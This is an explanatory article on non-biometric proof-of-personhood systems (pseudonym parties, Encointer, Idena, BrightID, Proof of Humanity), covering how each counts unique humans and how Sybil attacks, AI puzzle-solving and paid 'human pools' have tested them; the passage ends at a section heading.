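# Non-biometric crypto proof-of-personhood projects and their record against fake accounts

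## The problem of one account per person, and Bryan Ford's pseudonym parties

Proof of personhood is a way to give each person one online account or token without needing to know who they are. Governments and companies can count people by checking names or scanning irises. A smaller group of projects, most of them connected to cryptocurrency, has tried to do this without either. They include computer scientist Bryan Ford's pseudonym parties, Idena, BrightID, Kleros's Proof of Humanity, and Gitcoin Passport, now called Human Passport.

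Proof of personhood is needed because an online account costs almost nothing. When a website counts votes by account, or a fund pays out grants or income by account, whoever makes the most accounts gets the most votes or money. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor controls many accounts in a system that assumes one account per person. Blockchains make these attacks especially easy. Anyone who holds a blockchain account's private key, a secret number, can act as its owner, and a laptop can generate thousands of these keys in seconds.

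Any defence against fake accounts has to establish both humanness, meaning that a human is behind an account, and uniqueness, meaning that this human has no other account. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle of warped letters or traffic lights in front of a sign-up form, tests only humanness. One person can solve many CAPTCHAs and open many accounts, as the 33C3 Public Wiki's *PoParty* (2016), the listing for an early pseudonym party, pointed out.

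CAPTCHAs have become unreliable even as tests of whether a visitor is human. According to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* (2026), low-cost machine learning solved Google's reCAPTCHA v2 about 70% of the time in 2016, and by 2024 a research team had a model that solved it every time. Newer interactive puzzles, in which the visitor drags, rotates or clicks things in order, work somewhat better. In *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), human testers solved 94.1% of 4,000 such puzzles, while three commercial AI models solved between 49% and 69%. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best model solved 90% on clean pages and 62% of the harder variants. When the researchers also checked how each model had clicked and dragged to reach the answer, the top score was 45%, and the model that had scored 90% fell to 24%.

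Current models probably score at least this high, since newer ones have already replaced several of those tested. The scores are also for single attempts. If a site allows three independent tries, a bot that passes 62% of the time gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.38³, or about 95%. A CAPTCHA can still slow automation down, but a site cannot use it to count how many different people are behind its accounts.

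Four tests bring out the differences between the projects:

- Can software pass the check?
- Can one person hold several accounts?
- Can someone buy or rent a real person's account? A check may work perfectly on the day and still fail here, because a private key changes hands as easily as a password.
- Did enough people join? A vote or an income for everybody needs more than a few hundred members. Small systems also give attackers little reason to bother, so a clean record from one of them is weak evidence.

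### One body, one token

Ford's idea is to count people by their bodies, since each person has only one and it can be in only one place at a time. He dates the first draft to September 2006 in *Personhood*, a running list of his work. Ford and Strauss (2008) published the paper two years later as *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*. They argued that anonymity is blamed for a problem caused by accounts being disposable. A site can ban a spammer, but the spammer just opens another account. They proposed giving each person one lasting pseudonym per service, with no visible link between that person's pseudonyms on different services.

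To get one, people would go to a party. In the slides for their talk, Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Accountable Pseudonyms*, sketched a yearly event at which each attendee receives a paper certificate and a hand stamp, the stamp being there to stop anyone from queueing twice. The later versions replace the paper with a phone, and run roughly like this:

1. Organisers announce a place and a deadline. People gather in an enclosed space, such as a lobby or a roped-off part of a park. Nobody shows identification, and anyone may wear a mask.
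2. At the deadline the organisers close the entrances. People may leave after that, but no one may come in.
3. Attendees file out one at a time. Each shows a code on a phone, and an organiser scans one code per person. The code carries a public key, the shareable counterpart of a private key that stays with the attendee.
4. The organisers publish the list of scanned keys. Anyone can compare its length with the number of people who were there.
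5. Each key on the list now works as an anonymous token until the next party, a week or a year later depending on the schedule. Then it expires, and its owner has to turn up again.

Expiry limits how long a lost, stolen or sold token can be misused. It also lets someone who has lost their phone, papers and passwords start again by attending the next party. When parties are held in many places, all the doors have to close at the same moment so that nobody can collect tokens in more than one place.

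The 2017 paper *Proof-of-Personhood*, by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, gave the idea the name the field now uses and worked out the cryptography. Each attendee picks a secret number *x*. The attendee's phone converts the organisers' published file of party details into a point *H* on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The attendee's public key for that party is *X′* = *xH*. Each party has a different *H*, so the same secret produces a new key each time and an observer cannot link the keys.

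To open an account with a service, the token's owner signs a message with a linkable ring signature. The signature proves that one of the keys on the party's list produced it, without revealing which. It also contains a tag that is always the same for a given key at a given service. The service stores each tag and refuses to open a second account for the same one.

Borge and colleagues wanted to use this system for a cryptocurrency called PoPCoin. In Bitcoin, the chance of creating new coins grows with the computing power a participant buys. PoPCoin would instead pick the next creator at random from the token holders, each with an equal chance. Over time, this would give each holder a small basic income. They imagined PoPCoin starting as one town's currency, with a party every few months, and merging with neighbouring towns' currencies if it became popular.

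In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) extended the aim from currency to voting and set four goals. Inclusion means that any real person can take part, whatever their nationality, wealth, education or connections. Equality means that each person gets one vote and cannot buy more. Security means protecting individuals from theft of their tokens and the group from fake members. Privacy, as Ford defines it, includes freedom from bribery and duress, which makes it by far the hardest of the four to deliver.

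### Real tokens and fake ones

The 2008 slides end with a list of open questions, including whether a "rich evil person" could collect many identities by paying people to attend. Closing the doors on time doesn't prevent this, because the hired attendees are all separate, real people.

To counter bribery and coercion, Ford borrows a technique from research on electronic voting. Each attendee leaving the lobby gets a single-use ticket, hands over any device that could record, and enters a curtained booth alone. A machine there prints one real token and several fake ones. The attendee knows that the real one came out first, but nobody can prove outside the booth which is which. Votes cast with fake tokens appear to go through but aren't counted. A bribed attendee can therefore sell a fake as the real one and still vote freely with the real token. If an abuser is waiting outside the curtain,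 Ford suggests that the attendee use the real token inside the booth to delegate their vote to a party or a trusted friend, then throw the token away.

People seem able to follow this. *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood* (Merino and Ford, 2025) reports a user study of a prototype voter registration kiosk, in which 96% of participants understood what a fake credential was for and 76% made at least one. Only 53% said they would make one in real life, so a vote buyer could still target a fair number of people.

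The trick works only if the buyer never finds out whether a token counted. A secret ballot can hide this, but the buyer can see whether a grant or a monthly payment arrives. So the booth protects Ford's voting system far better than it would protect the basic income that PoPCoin was supposed to provide.

### Fifty tokens too many

Dishonest organisers are a different danger from dishonest attendees. Suppose two towns hold parties with the same noon deadline. In the northern town, 200 people come and the organiser publishes 200 keys. In the southern town, 120 people come, but the organiser publishes 170 keys, including 50 of their own. If nobody objects, that organiser controls 50 of the 370 tokens, or 13.5% of the vote. The shared deadline doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to attend a party for the organiser to add the extra keys.

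Anyone who counted heads in the southern lobby would find the list 50 too long. In the version that Borge and colleagues designed, a party has several organisers, and every attendee passes each of them in turn. The scheme needs only one honest organiser, who would have 120 keys on record. Independent observers also film the event, and the organisers publish a digital fingerprint of the video alongside the list, so that people can detect whether the video is later replaced. For events far away, Ford adds a secret lottery that sends a few volunteers from the northern town to the southern party as ordinary guests. They reveal themselves only afterwards, with their own footage.

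Even when fraud is detected, the tokens are anonymous, so no one can tell which 50 of the 170 are false. The northern town can reject the whole list, which strips 120 honest people of their votes, or accept it with the false tokens included. Ford's remedy for small events is for attendees to complain in public, refuse to co-sign the list, and go to a different party next time. This punishes the organiser at the next party but does not fix the current one.

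Extra tokens are also harder to spot at larger events. Fifty would stand out in a crowd of 120, but they are only 1% of a crowd of 5,000, and Ford asks only that the list match attendance "closely if not exactly". An organiser can hide fraud within whatever margin the public allows for honest miscounting. Recordings are also weaker evidence than they once were. Ford already worried in 2020 that organisers might fake footage of an event that never happened, so he relies on travelling witnesses, whom a cheat would have to identify and bribe one by one. If the southern organiser pays 50 real strangers to stand in the lobby, every head count and video will match the list, and only the booth offers any protection.

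### The parties that took place

The first party on record ran for an hour on 29 December 2016 at 33C3, a hackers' congress in Hamburg. Nordberg (2017, *PoP-parties*) asked the project's mailing list how it had gone, and a member of the team at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, recalled that around 30 people had taken part. They all got tokens, which let them vote the congress talks up or down. *Proof of Personhood tokens on the Ethereum blockchain* (Roussel, 2017), a student report from the team's laboratory, records a second party in Lausanne in 2017.

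After that, the laboratory held parties regularly on its own campus. The project's old website, EPFL DEDIS's *Towards a People-Centric Digital World* (2018), lists a "first test" party in November 2017 and the fourteenth in November 2018, when they were happening every two weeks. The site gives no attendance figures. It advertised for partners to hold parties elsewhere. EPFL has since moved the site to a web archive.

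Roussel had already identified several obstacles. Registering everybody becomes impractical beyond a certain crowd size, simultaneous parties raise the question of who vouches for the organisers, attendees might sell their tokens, and hardly any website accepted the tokens. Recording a party on the Ethereum blockchain also cost about $100 at the time. *Anonymous Proof-of-Presence Groups for Messaging and Voting* (Camacho, Fleischer and colleagues, January 2021) described a new app by a team of ten EPFL students. The app could create an organisation and run a roll call, but its polls and meetings did not exist yet, and the students left it for others to finish. C4DT's *Proof-of-Personhood*, a university showcase entry last edited in March 2024, lists the centre's support for the project as "Inactive" and the laboratory's as "Unknown". Ford has continued working on the theory, with talks and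 papers on coercion-resistant voting up to July 2026.

None of the reports on these parties mentions an attempt to cheat, but this is very weak evidence that the design resists cheating, because it has been tried with few people and for small stakes. At the Hamburg party, about 30 people came out of curiosity, and a token only gave its holder a say in ranking conference talks.

### Encointer, the longest field test

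Much better evidence comes from Encointer, a separate project that adapted the idea for neighbourhood currencies. In *Encointer*, Brenzikofer (2019) replaced the single large party with regular small meetings, all held at the same time. The system assigns people to meetings at random, so that a group of friends can't arrange to vouch for one another's fake identities. Participants attest that the others at their meeting are there in person, and those who pass receive newly issued local money as a basic income.

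Attending one meeting doesn't prove that a person has only one account. They could use one account at this meeting and another at the next, and each would then have a genuine attendance. But they couldn't give both accounts an unbroken record, because they can use only one at each meeting. Brenzikofer therefore treats a claim to uniqueness as stronger the more consecutive meetings its owner has attended.

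Encointer runs on Kusama, a blockchain network, and has relied largely on grants from Kusama's treasury. Its latest funding request (Encointer, 2026) lists three communities, in Zurich, Dar es Salaam (Tanzania) and Zaria (Nigeria). Encointer counted 141 active accounts in April 2025, a peak of 203 that September, and 149 in February 2026. An account is active if it did something during the month, so these counts can differ from the number of people who passed a meeting.

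The Tanzanian community, Nyota, is the most substantial. In an earlier report, Encointer counted 84 members across 18 gatherings, including 54 regulars with a verified record. By mid-2025 it put the active, verified membership above 100. Nyota's organiser, Mwaselela, writes in *What a community currency looks like from inside it* that 30 to 60 people have met every ten days for nearly two years. Each attendee receives 0.1 KSM, roughly 40 US cents at the exchange rate in Encointer's 2026 request, in a place where many members live on a few dollars a day. They pool the coins in a rotating fund for school fees, emergencies and business loans.

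So people will keep attending for years if the meetings pay a little and are useful in other ways. It may soon become clear whether they would come without the payment, because Kusama's voters rejected Encointer's funding request for the second half of 2025, and Mwaselela says that the subsidies to communities have stopped. One critic in the forum thread *Encointer Treasury Proposal* had called Encointer "a product that almost nobody uses". Encointer describes its communities as "of meaningful size in the hundreds", which is compatible with the critic's description.

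Encointer reports surprisingly little about cheating. The 2026 request covers new businesses and lending circles but gives no count of duplicate accounts caught or suspected. A second account would earn only 40 cents and some local currency per meeting, which is hardly worth a professional cheater's time. It would also be hard to hide in a group of 60 people who trade with each other every week, with or without a protocol. Nyota is decent evidence that small, regular meetings can work as a social institution, but it provides much less evidence of how they would hold up against an attacker with money.

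### Is it worth making people turn up?

Ford compared pseudonym parties with identity documents, biometrics, cryptocurrency stakes, networks of personal trust and other schemes, and concluded that only the parties could meet all four of his goals. He admits that the comparison is informal and subjective, and that it judges other schemes by goals their designers may not have had.

Some of the arguments are still strong. Officials can be bribed or fooled into issuing identity papers, and refugees often have none. Fingerprint and iris systems have to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. With a false-match rate of one in 100,000 and a billion people on file, a single iris would match about 10,000 strangers. Systems that give influence in proportion to money staked amount to one dollar, one vote. Vouching requires members to attest that a newcomer is a real person with no other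 account, but they have no way to know about other accounts.

Ford opposes doing everything online partly because he thinks nobody should have to solve a puzzle or pass an online Turing test to vote, and partly because a remote participant may be under someone else's control. Borge and colleagues had already pointed out that a check by video call has to rule out a recording. Even if the person on screen is real and live, there is no curtained booth, and someone behind the camera may be coercing them. Merino and Ford doubt that any online registration can resist coercion without unrealistic assumptions, and they cite Idena, where operators paid real people to pass the check and ran the resulting accounts.

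Requiring attendance also excludes people. Ford concedes that prisoners and people in police states can't come, but he worries more about ordinary cases, such as a nurse or bus driver who is on shift at the deadline. A worldwide party at noon in one country happens at three in the morning in another. Splitting the world into three federations of about eight time zones each would help, but people living near a border between two of them could then collect two tokens. Bad weather keeps people at home, and so does a pandemic like the one under way when Ford was writing. His inclusion goal promises a place to nearly every "able-bodied" person, an awkward qualifier because the scheme requires people to get to a particular place on time.

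Ford offers partial answers for people who can't attend. He would vary the hour from one party to the next, and he points out that ordinary elections also lose voters who can't get to the polls. For people who have to be at work, he suggests absentee registration, in which independent witnesses and tracking devices would confirm where they were while the doors were closed. These people would give up, for an hour or so, some of the privacy that the party is meant to protect.

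## Idena: timed puzzles and the people paid to solve them

Idena is a blockchain that keeps the shared deadline of Ford's pseudonym parties but lets people take part from home. Every one to three weeks, its members all go online at the same moment and solve puzzles for two minutes. The design works only if hardly anyone can solve two people's puzzles at once. An anonymous group of engineers started the project in October 2018 and launched the network in August 2019. Idena describes its method as a Turing test run "at the same time globally", without collecting personal data.

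People can take part in Idena's "ceremonies" from home, but the start time is inconvenient in some time zones. The ceremonies started at 13:30 UTC until 2023 and have started at 15:00 UTC since then, which is midnight in Tokyo and early morning in California.

### How a ceremony works

Idena's puzzles are called flips. Each shows the same four pictures in two different orders. In one order they tell a simple story, such as someone mixing flour, frying the batter and ending up with pancakes. In the other order they make no sense. Members create the flips themselves, starting from two random words. Under the protocol that Idena has published, a ceremony goes roughly like this:

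1. Shortly before the start, the network decides which members will solve which flips. The flips are still encrypted, so nobody can study them in advance.
2. At the start, each member's app unlocks eight flips and shows six. The other two are spares, in case the keys to some flips arrive late.
3. The member has two minutes to answer. The app first publishes only a digital fingerprint of the answers, and reveals the answers themselves after time is up, so that nobody can copy them.
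4. In a second session of about half an hour, members solve more flips and report bad ones. Their votes settle which order was right. If fewer than about two-thirds agree, the flip doesn't count.

A newcomer needs an invitation from an existing member, then rises from Newbie to Verified to Human by passing further ceremonies. Accounts ranked Verified or higher can vote. Accounts earn Idena's coin, iDNA, for passing ceremonies and for running a node, the program that checks and records the network's transactions.

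The two-minute limit holds each person to about one account. In the forum thread *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?*, a defender of the project estimated that a flip takes 12 to 15 seconds. At that rate, six flips take 72 to 90 seconds, which leaves too little time for another six. The defender conceded that some people, especially children, are twice as fast and could maintain two accounts, but thought nobody could consistently maintain three.

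*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), the most detailed study of the network, gives a similar ceiling of two accounts in rare cases and three in very rare ones, though it describes this estimate as anecdotal. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its coins; Ohlhaver does not. In *Validated identities*, Idena calls its accounts "semi-unique", which seems fair.

To discourage members from selling their accounts, Idena locks up 20% of everything an account earns. Anyone with the private key can withdraw this stake, but the account then loses its status, and regaining it takes at least three ceremonies in a row. An account that earns $14 per ceremony, the median in the study, has a stake worth $84 after 30 ceremonies if the coin's price holds. An owner who sells the key to a stranger can keep a copy, take the payment, and then withdraw the $84, leaving the buyer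 with an account without status. The buyer would also have to solve flips at every ceremony, because an account that keeps missing ceremonies eventually loses its status and its stake.

All this assumes that the seller once owned the account, so it does nothing to stop an employer who creates the account, keeps the key, and pays someone else to solve the flips.

### Could software pass?

Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. They don't explain how they established this, and a bot that passed would look much like any other member. But the claim is plausible for those years. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) reports that conventional image classifiers solved only about 60% of Idena's early flips, compared with 50% for guessing.

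Language models did much better on the same collection of 11,674 flips. In most of the tests, one model wrote a caption for each picture, and a second model read the captions and chose the more sensible story. The best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, got 77.9% right, and the best open one got 75.5%. A combination of 15 models reached 85.2%. Idena's members averaged 95.3%, but this slightly overstates their accuracy because their own majority defined the right answers and the researchers had excluded the flips on which no majority formed.

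These models are now old, and Plesner and colleagues left out even OpenAI's o1 because of its cost and technical problems. There seems to be no published test of a 2026 model on flips, but the best ones would most likely come close to the human score. In Idena's favour, it began adding noise to the pictures in August 2022 to confuse image recognition. The study used older flips, so its scores come from clean pictures.

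A bot can pass a session without being as accurate as humans. If passing takes at least five right answers out of six, and each answer is independent of the others, a solver with accuracy *p* passes with probability *p*⁶ + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*). The last column shows how the chances change if four right answers are enough.

| Solver | Accuracy per flip | Passes if 5 of 6 needed | Passes if 4 of 6 needed |
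|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 11% | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9% | 60% | 87% |
| 15-model combination | 85.2% | 78% | 95% |
| Idena's members | 95.3% | 97% | 99.8% |

Even under the stricter rule, someone running 1,000 accounts with the 15-model combination would get about 780 of them through a session. The two-minute limit wouldn't prevent this, because software can work on a thousand sets of flips at once. So once software can pass, Idena can no longer verify that an account belongs to a human or that each human has only one account.

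Idena also considers an account's longer record. According to Plesner and colleagues, Verified status requires 75% correct answers and Human status requires 92%. The 15-model combination would qualify for Verified status, which is enough to vote, but not for Human status. The need for invitations may be a bigger obstacle to a bot operator than the flips are, since replacing an account that fails for good requires a new invitation.

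For several years Idena has offered a prize for software that solves flips. In February 2026 its *Flip challenge* page still listed "No winner" at all ten levels, which run from $1,000 for 71% accuracy to a total of $55,000 for 80%. The contest's conditions make this weak evidence that flips resist AI. An entry must be open source and work without an internet connection, which excludes GPT-4 Turbo and every other model that runs only on its owner's servers. It must also average the required accuracy over three ceremonies, on new flips collected by the Idena team. The team judges the contest, pays in its own coin, may cancel at any time, and lists the testing protocol as "to be specified".

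Plesner and colleagues scored 80.1% to 83.3% using only combinations of open models. That is above the contest's top prize level, but the flips were old, and the researchers don't mention entering. Anyone already making money from a working bot would have good reason not to enter.

### Hired solvers

The attack that nearly brought Idena down needed no AI. As membership passed 6,000 in the first 18 months, groups of accounts began sending their earnings to the same address at the same time, and the money went on to exchanges and never came back. Modified versions of Idena's app turned up that hid the private key from the person using it. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who solved flips or found others to do so for pay in local currency. (Ohlhaver and colleagues once give the year as 2022, but the messages they reproduce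 are from 2020.)

In puppeteering, an operator recruits real people to pass the check and controls the resulting accounts. Some recruits never learned that their account had a private key, and others had seen the key but didn't know what it was for.

This was profitable because the rewards were well above local wages. An account earned roughly $2 to $14 per ceremony for at most half an hour's work. The study estimated that the median wage for half an hour was about $1.09 in Russia and $0.36 in Indonesia. At those rates, an operator would keep between $0.91 of a $2 reward in Russia and $13.64 of a $14 reward in Indonesia. How much operators actually paid is unknown. One operator in Egypt shared a video of children taking part, and it is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

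Idena tried to alert the recruits by putting watermarks on the flips. Few recruits seem to have left their operators as a result, and the pools kept growing.

### Delegation and the growth of pools

In March 2021 Idena decided to bring the pools into the open rather than expel the accounts it suspected, because expulsion would have led the operators to hide the next ones better. A new rule called delegation let many accounts publicly join under one operator and share one node. The operator received their rewards and could terminate the accounts, without needing their private keys. In exchange, the whole pool got a single vote.

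This made large pools visible, but it also made them cheaper to run. Ohlhaver and colleagues write a pool's profit per ceremony before and after the change as:

- Before: *P* = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*)
- After: *P* = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

Here *a* is the number of accounts, *c* the reward for the ceremony, *m* the reward for running a node (called mining), *t* the cost of a person's time at the ceremony, and *n* the cost of the node. Subtracting the first line from the second gives a saving of (*a* − 1)*n*. Someone with a single account therefore saves nothing, while a pool of 500 accounts saves the cost of 499 nodes and still collects 500 mining rewards.

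The network grew to a peak of 15,778 accounts in mid-April 2022, but nearly all of the growth was in pools. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while solo accounts fell from 62% to 27%. The number of solo accounts stayed between about 4,100 and 5,400 throughout. This range is a better guide than the peak to how many people had joined independently, though it leaves out families and friends who shared small pools.

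Operators also sold their coins as soon as they received them, which lowered the price and the value of everyone else's rewards. Because accounts in a pool shared nodes, the number of nodes fell from 40% of the number of accounts to 9%, leaving fewer independent computers to verify the blockchain. By May 2022, members were openly discussing whether the network would collapse.

### Paid workers or willing customers?

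Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the transactions of all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. In each, they found accounts acting at the same moment or in rapid sequence, as if one person were working through a list of keys. They also found earnings flowing to the operator, in some cases including coins an account had earned before it joined the pool. They concluded that the operators of all 31 pools had access to their members' private keys.

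Transfers between pools suggested that some had the same owner, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 separate entities. In May 2022 these entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and 48% of its rewards. The largest three, one Russian, one Indonesian and one of unknown origin, had about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The true totals may be higher, because these figures exclude another 84 unexamined pools of intermediate size, which had 21.5% of the accounts.

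An operator's access to a member's key doesn't prove that the member is a puppet. Running a node all day, keeping a stable connection, updating software and changing coins into local money is a nuisance, and the member might knowingly pay the operator to do it. Many people leave their coins with an exchange for much the same reason. Some operators defended their pools this way, and the Indonesian operator argued that Idena needed pools to grow.

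Ohlhaver and colleagues consider this unlikely for the big pools. Since Idena introduced delegation, nobody has had to give up a key to get help with a node. They found no advertising for such a service, no lawsuits, and no complaints from customers cheated by their operators, although they should have found a few among thousands of accounts. Operators, however, complained that members had run off with funds the operators considered their own. The Russian and Indonesian operators, who together held about 14% of all accounts, openly said they paid people to attend.

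The admissions are much better evidence than the lack of complaints. A recruit in Indonesia might not complain on Idena's forum because they were satisfied or because they had never heard of it. The study relies on transactions and on messages from operators and other members, not on interviews with recruits, so how much the recruits understood is mostly guesswork. It is safe to say that around 14% of accounts belonged to paid workers and that other people could control about 40%. The second figure matters more for stopping Sybil attacks, because an operator with 1,000 keys controls 1,000 accounts whether or not the people who solved the flips were deceived.

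Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that Idena's success at filtering out bots worsened the problem of humans who act on orders. Bots didn't work and bought accounts were risky, so the cheapest way left to control many accounts was to hire people. They expect the same in any system that pays people worldwide for proving they are human. Idena is only one case, but the incentive exists wherever the reward is higher than local pay for a few minutes' work.

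They also advise against banning pools. On the blockchain, a family that shares a node can look identical to a boss with 20 employees, and telling them apart would mean spying on private conversations. They would rather give less weight to accounts that act together.

### One vote per pool

Idena was already doing a simple version of this by giving each pool one vote, regardless of its size. As a result, in May 2022 pools of more than 15 accounts held 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of votes. Solo accounts made up 27% of accounts and had about 89% of votes, so they could still change the rules.

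An operator could have tried to regain the votes by releasing accounts from the pool, but the researchers saw no operator do this. Released accounts had to wait three ceremonies before they could vote, which gave everyone else time to react. An operator could also have kept hired accounts out of the pool from the start by paying for a node for each. These would have counted as solo accounts, so the independent members' real share of the vote may have been somewhat below 89%.

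### Paying for stakes instead of heads

Members voted to change how Idena pays rewards. In March 2022, *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022) proposed replacing the rewards for an account's age with rewards proportional to its stake raised to the power 0.9. Members could now add coins to their stake, but a bigger stake would not bring more votes. Idena's *IIP-5* extended the formula to mining rewards, partly to cut the income of pools that did not add to their accounts' stakes.

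Suppose an operator divides a stake *S* equally among *k* accounts. The total reward is proportional to *k*(*S*/*k*)^0.9, which equals *k*^0.1 × *S*^0.9. With 100 accounts, the operator would earn about 1.6 times as much as with one account holding the same total stake, compared with 100 times as much if every account earned the same reward. The new formula therefore makes it hardly worth recruiting and paying 99 more people.

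Staking takes Idena a long way from equal rewards per person, since someone who stakes ten times as much as a neighbour now earns about eight times as much. Idena calls the scheme "quadratic staking", but a true square-root rule would use a power of 0.5. That would leave small stakers better off, but a stake split across 100 accounts would then earn ten times as much as the same stake in one, and hiring people would become profitable again. Any power between 0 and 1 involves this trade-off, because raising it reduces the reward for extra accounts but increases the reward for extra money.

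Some big pools did disappear. The network of unknown origin peaked at 1,280 accounts in June 2022 and collapsed after *IIP-5* took effect. The Indonesian pool grew to more than 1,400 accounts within a year, then closed after two later rule changes. The timing fits the theory, but the coin's price had also been falling, and a low enough price would have made hired solvers unprofitable under any formula. The new rules also don't prevent an operator with plenty of coins from staking them on hired accounts. In August 2026 Karma, a site that profiles crypto projects, still described Idena's identity as "puppet-resistant", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

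The network has shrunk since 2022, though its present size is unclear. Idena splits its blockchain into more parallel sections, called shards, as membership grows. It had four in late 2021, two in September 2022, and one from that November until at least early 2024. The ceremonies continued, reaching their 153rd round by January 2025. A year later, Human Passport stopped counting an Idena account as evidence that a user is human, according to Passport's *Idena Stamp (Retired)*.

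## BrightID and Proof of Humanity: vouching by people who know each other

BrightID and Proof of Humanity rely on most people having friends, relatives or colleagues who can confirm that they exist. Neither uses a shared deadline. BrightID keeps its members' names and faces private and looks for fake accounts in the pattern of connections between them. Proof of Humanity publishes every member's face, pays people to find fakes, and sends disputes to an online jury.

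### BrightID's map of acquaintances

Two people connect on BrightID when one scans a code on the other's phone and both confirm. Each then sees the other's name and photo, but BrightID's servers receive only a link between two pseudonymous accounts. BrightID aims to let people "prove to applications that they aren't using multiple accounts", according to its design paper, *Universal Proof of Uniqueness* (2020). This is a claim about uniqueness, and keeping out bots is mostly up to the members, who are supposed to connect only to people they know.

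The design assumes that a cheat can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another, but can get only a few real people to connect to them. The fakes should form a cluster with few links to everyone else. SybilRank, an algorithm that BrightID drew on, searches for such clusters by spreading trust from a few accounts known to be genuine, called seeds. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its connections. After a limited number of rounds, the accounts with the least trust for their number of connections are the most suspicious.

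Suppose each real account has 20 connections and holds one unit of trust. A cheat runs 1,000 fake accounts and has tricked five real people into each connecting to one of them. Each round, those five people pass a total of 5 × 1/20 = 0.25 units to the fakes. After ten rounds the fakes hold at most 2.5 units in total, an average of 0.0025 each, which is 1/400 of what a real account holds.

Now suppose Maria keeps just two accounts. She connects one to six colleagues and the other to six old school friends, and the two groups don't know each other. Each account receives 6 × 1/20 = 0.3 units per round from real people, the same as an honest newcomer with six friends. All her connections are genuine, and no analysis of the graph can identify her second account, because two honest people with those friends would produce the same graph.

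Someone who belonged to both circles could flag one of the accounts as a duplicate. But the servers can't compare Maria's two photos, because the system protects members' privacy by keeping photos off the servers.

BrightID's design makes a second account harder to get. Each account gets its verification through one "primary group", which should consist of the person's closest contacts, such as immediate family. More than half of the group's members must approve the choice, and any member can veto it. Someone whose colleagues are the primary group for her first account would therefore have to persuade another group, such as her school friends, that they are her closest circle. They might well agree, since they have no way of knowing about the first group.

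The reward system gives Maria's friends little reason to ask. Members earn reputation points, called stars, when the people they connect to become verified, and lose stars they have staked when those people don't. Her friends therefore earn stars if her second account is verified.

### Setting the cut-off

Tuenti, a Spanish social network, used SybilRank to list suspicious accounts, which its workers checked by hand. They found many more duplicates this way than through user reports. BrightID considered manual checks impractical, so it needed a score above which an account would pass automatically. It proposed adding simulated attacks to the graph, seeing how the fake accounts ranked, and choosing a cut-off with a tolerable number of errors. A higher cut-off keeps out more fakes but also shuts out real people with few contacts. The simulations also cover only the attacks that someone thought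 of, and no cut-off can distinguish Maria from an honest person with six friends.

An honest community, such as a village where people know only one another, can also look like an attack because it forms a cluster with few links to the rest of the network. BrightID's answer was to appoint new seed groups for such communities. A dishonest seed group could vouch for a whole cluster of fakes, so members of other seed groups would audit it and "aggressively revoke" its status if it did badly.

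Newcomers who knew nobody on BrightID could join verification parties, which were video calls with existing members. The members saw a live face, but after a few minutes' conversation they knew much less about a newcomer than a colleague would. The newcomer could join another call under a different name, and would be caught only if somebody recognised them.

BrightID later added Aura, a system in which people rate one another's accounts. Raters can use knowledge that a graph leaves out, such as having seen the same face twice. But they can mark someone down for having a second account only if they know about it, and groups of friends can rate one another generously.

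BrightID has a better defense against the sale of accounts. Each member names at least three trusted connections, and any two of them can help the member replace a lost or stolen private key. Someone who sells a key can therefore take the money and then recover the account, which makes the buyer's key useless. This works much like Idena's locked stake and has the same weakness, because an operator who sets up accounts for recruits can also choose their trusted connections.

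The 2020 design paper describes how BrightID was supposed to work, and is very little evidence of how the network held up once applications attached money to its accounts.

### Proof of Humanity: faces, deposits and a jury

The Proof of Humanity registry launched in 2021 on the Ethereum blockchain. Kleros, which runs an online court, built it with Santiago Siri's universal basic income project. Kleros' *Proof of Humanity* describes the registry as "duplicate and bot-proof", and Proof of Humanity's *Unlocking New Possibilities* calls it "AI-resistant".

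An applicant submits a name, a photo, a short video and a deposit. In the video, the applicant shows the address of their blockchain account and says a set sentence. An existing member then vouches for them, which is supposed to mean that the two have met in person. After that, according to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ*, anyone has three and a half days to challenge the application. If nobody does, the applicant is registered for a year and gets the deposit back.

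Challengers put down their own deposit, which they forfeit if they lose. If they win, they get it back and also take the applicant's deposit, minus the court's fees, as Proof of Humanity's *Proof Humanity Tutorial (Remove & Challenge)* explains. The court draws jurors at random from people who have staked PNK, Kleros's token, and bigger stakes improve the odds of being drawn. It then pays jurors who voted with the majority and fines those who didn't.

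If the jury rejects a profile as a duplicate or a stolen identity, everyone who vouched for it is also removed from the registry, which makes vouching for a stranger risky, at least in theory.

Proof of Humanity is non-biometric only in that no machine scans a body to issue the credential. People, including jurors, decide who gets in, but they use faces and voices. Kleros expects challengers to use facial recognition and speech analysis to find duplicates, and says such software can usually tell identical twins apart. People who can't speak, or whose religion forbids them to show their face, can't register.

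Publishing faces would probably catch Maria despite her two circles of friends, because anyone could match her two videos. Matching is much easier in a small registry than in a worldwide one. With 19,000 people on file and a false-match rate of one in 100,000, a search would produce about one false alarm for every five newcomers, which a person could check by eye.

### Bounties for small mistakes

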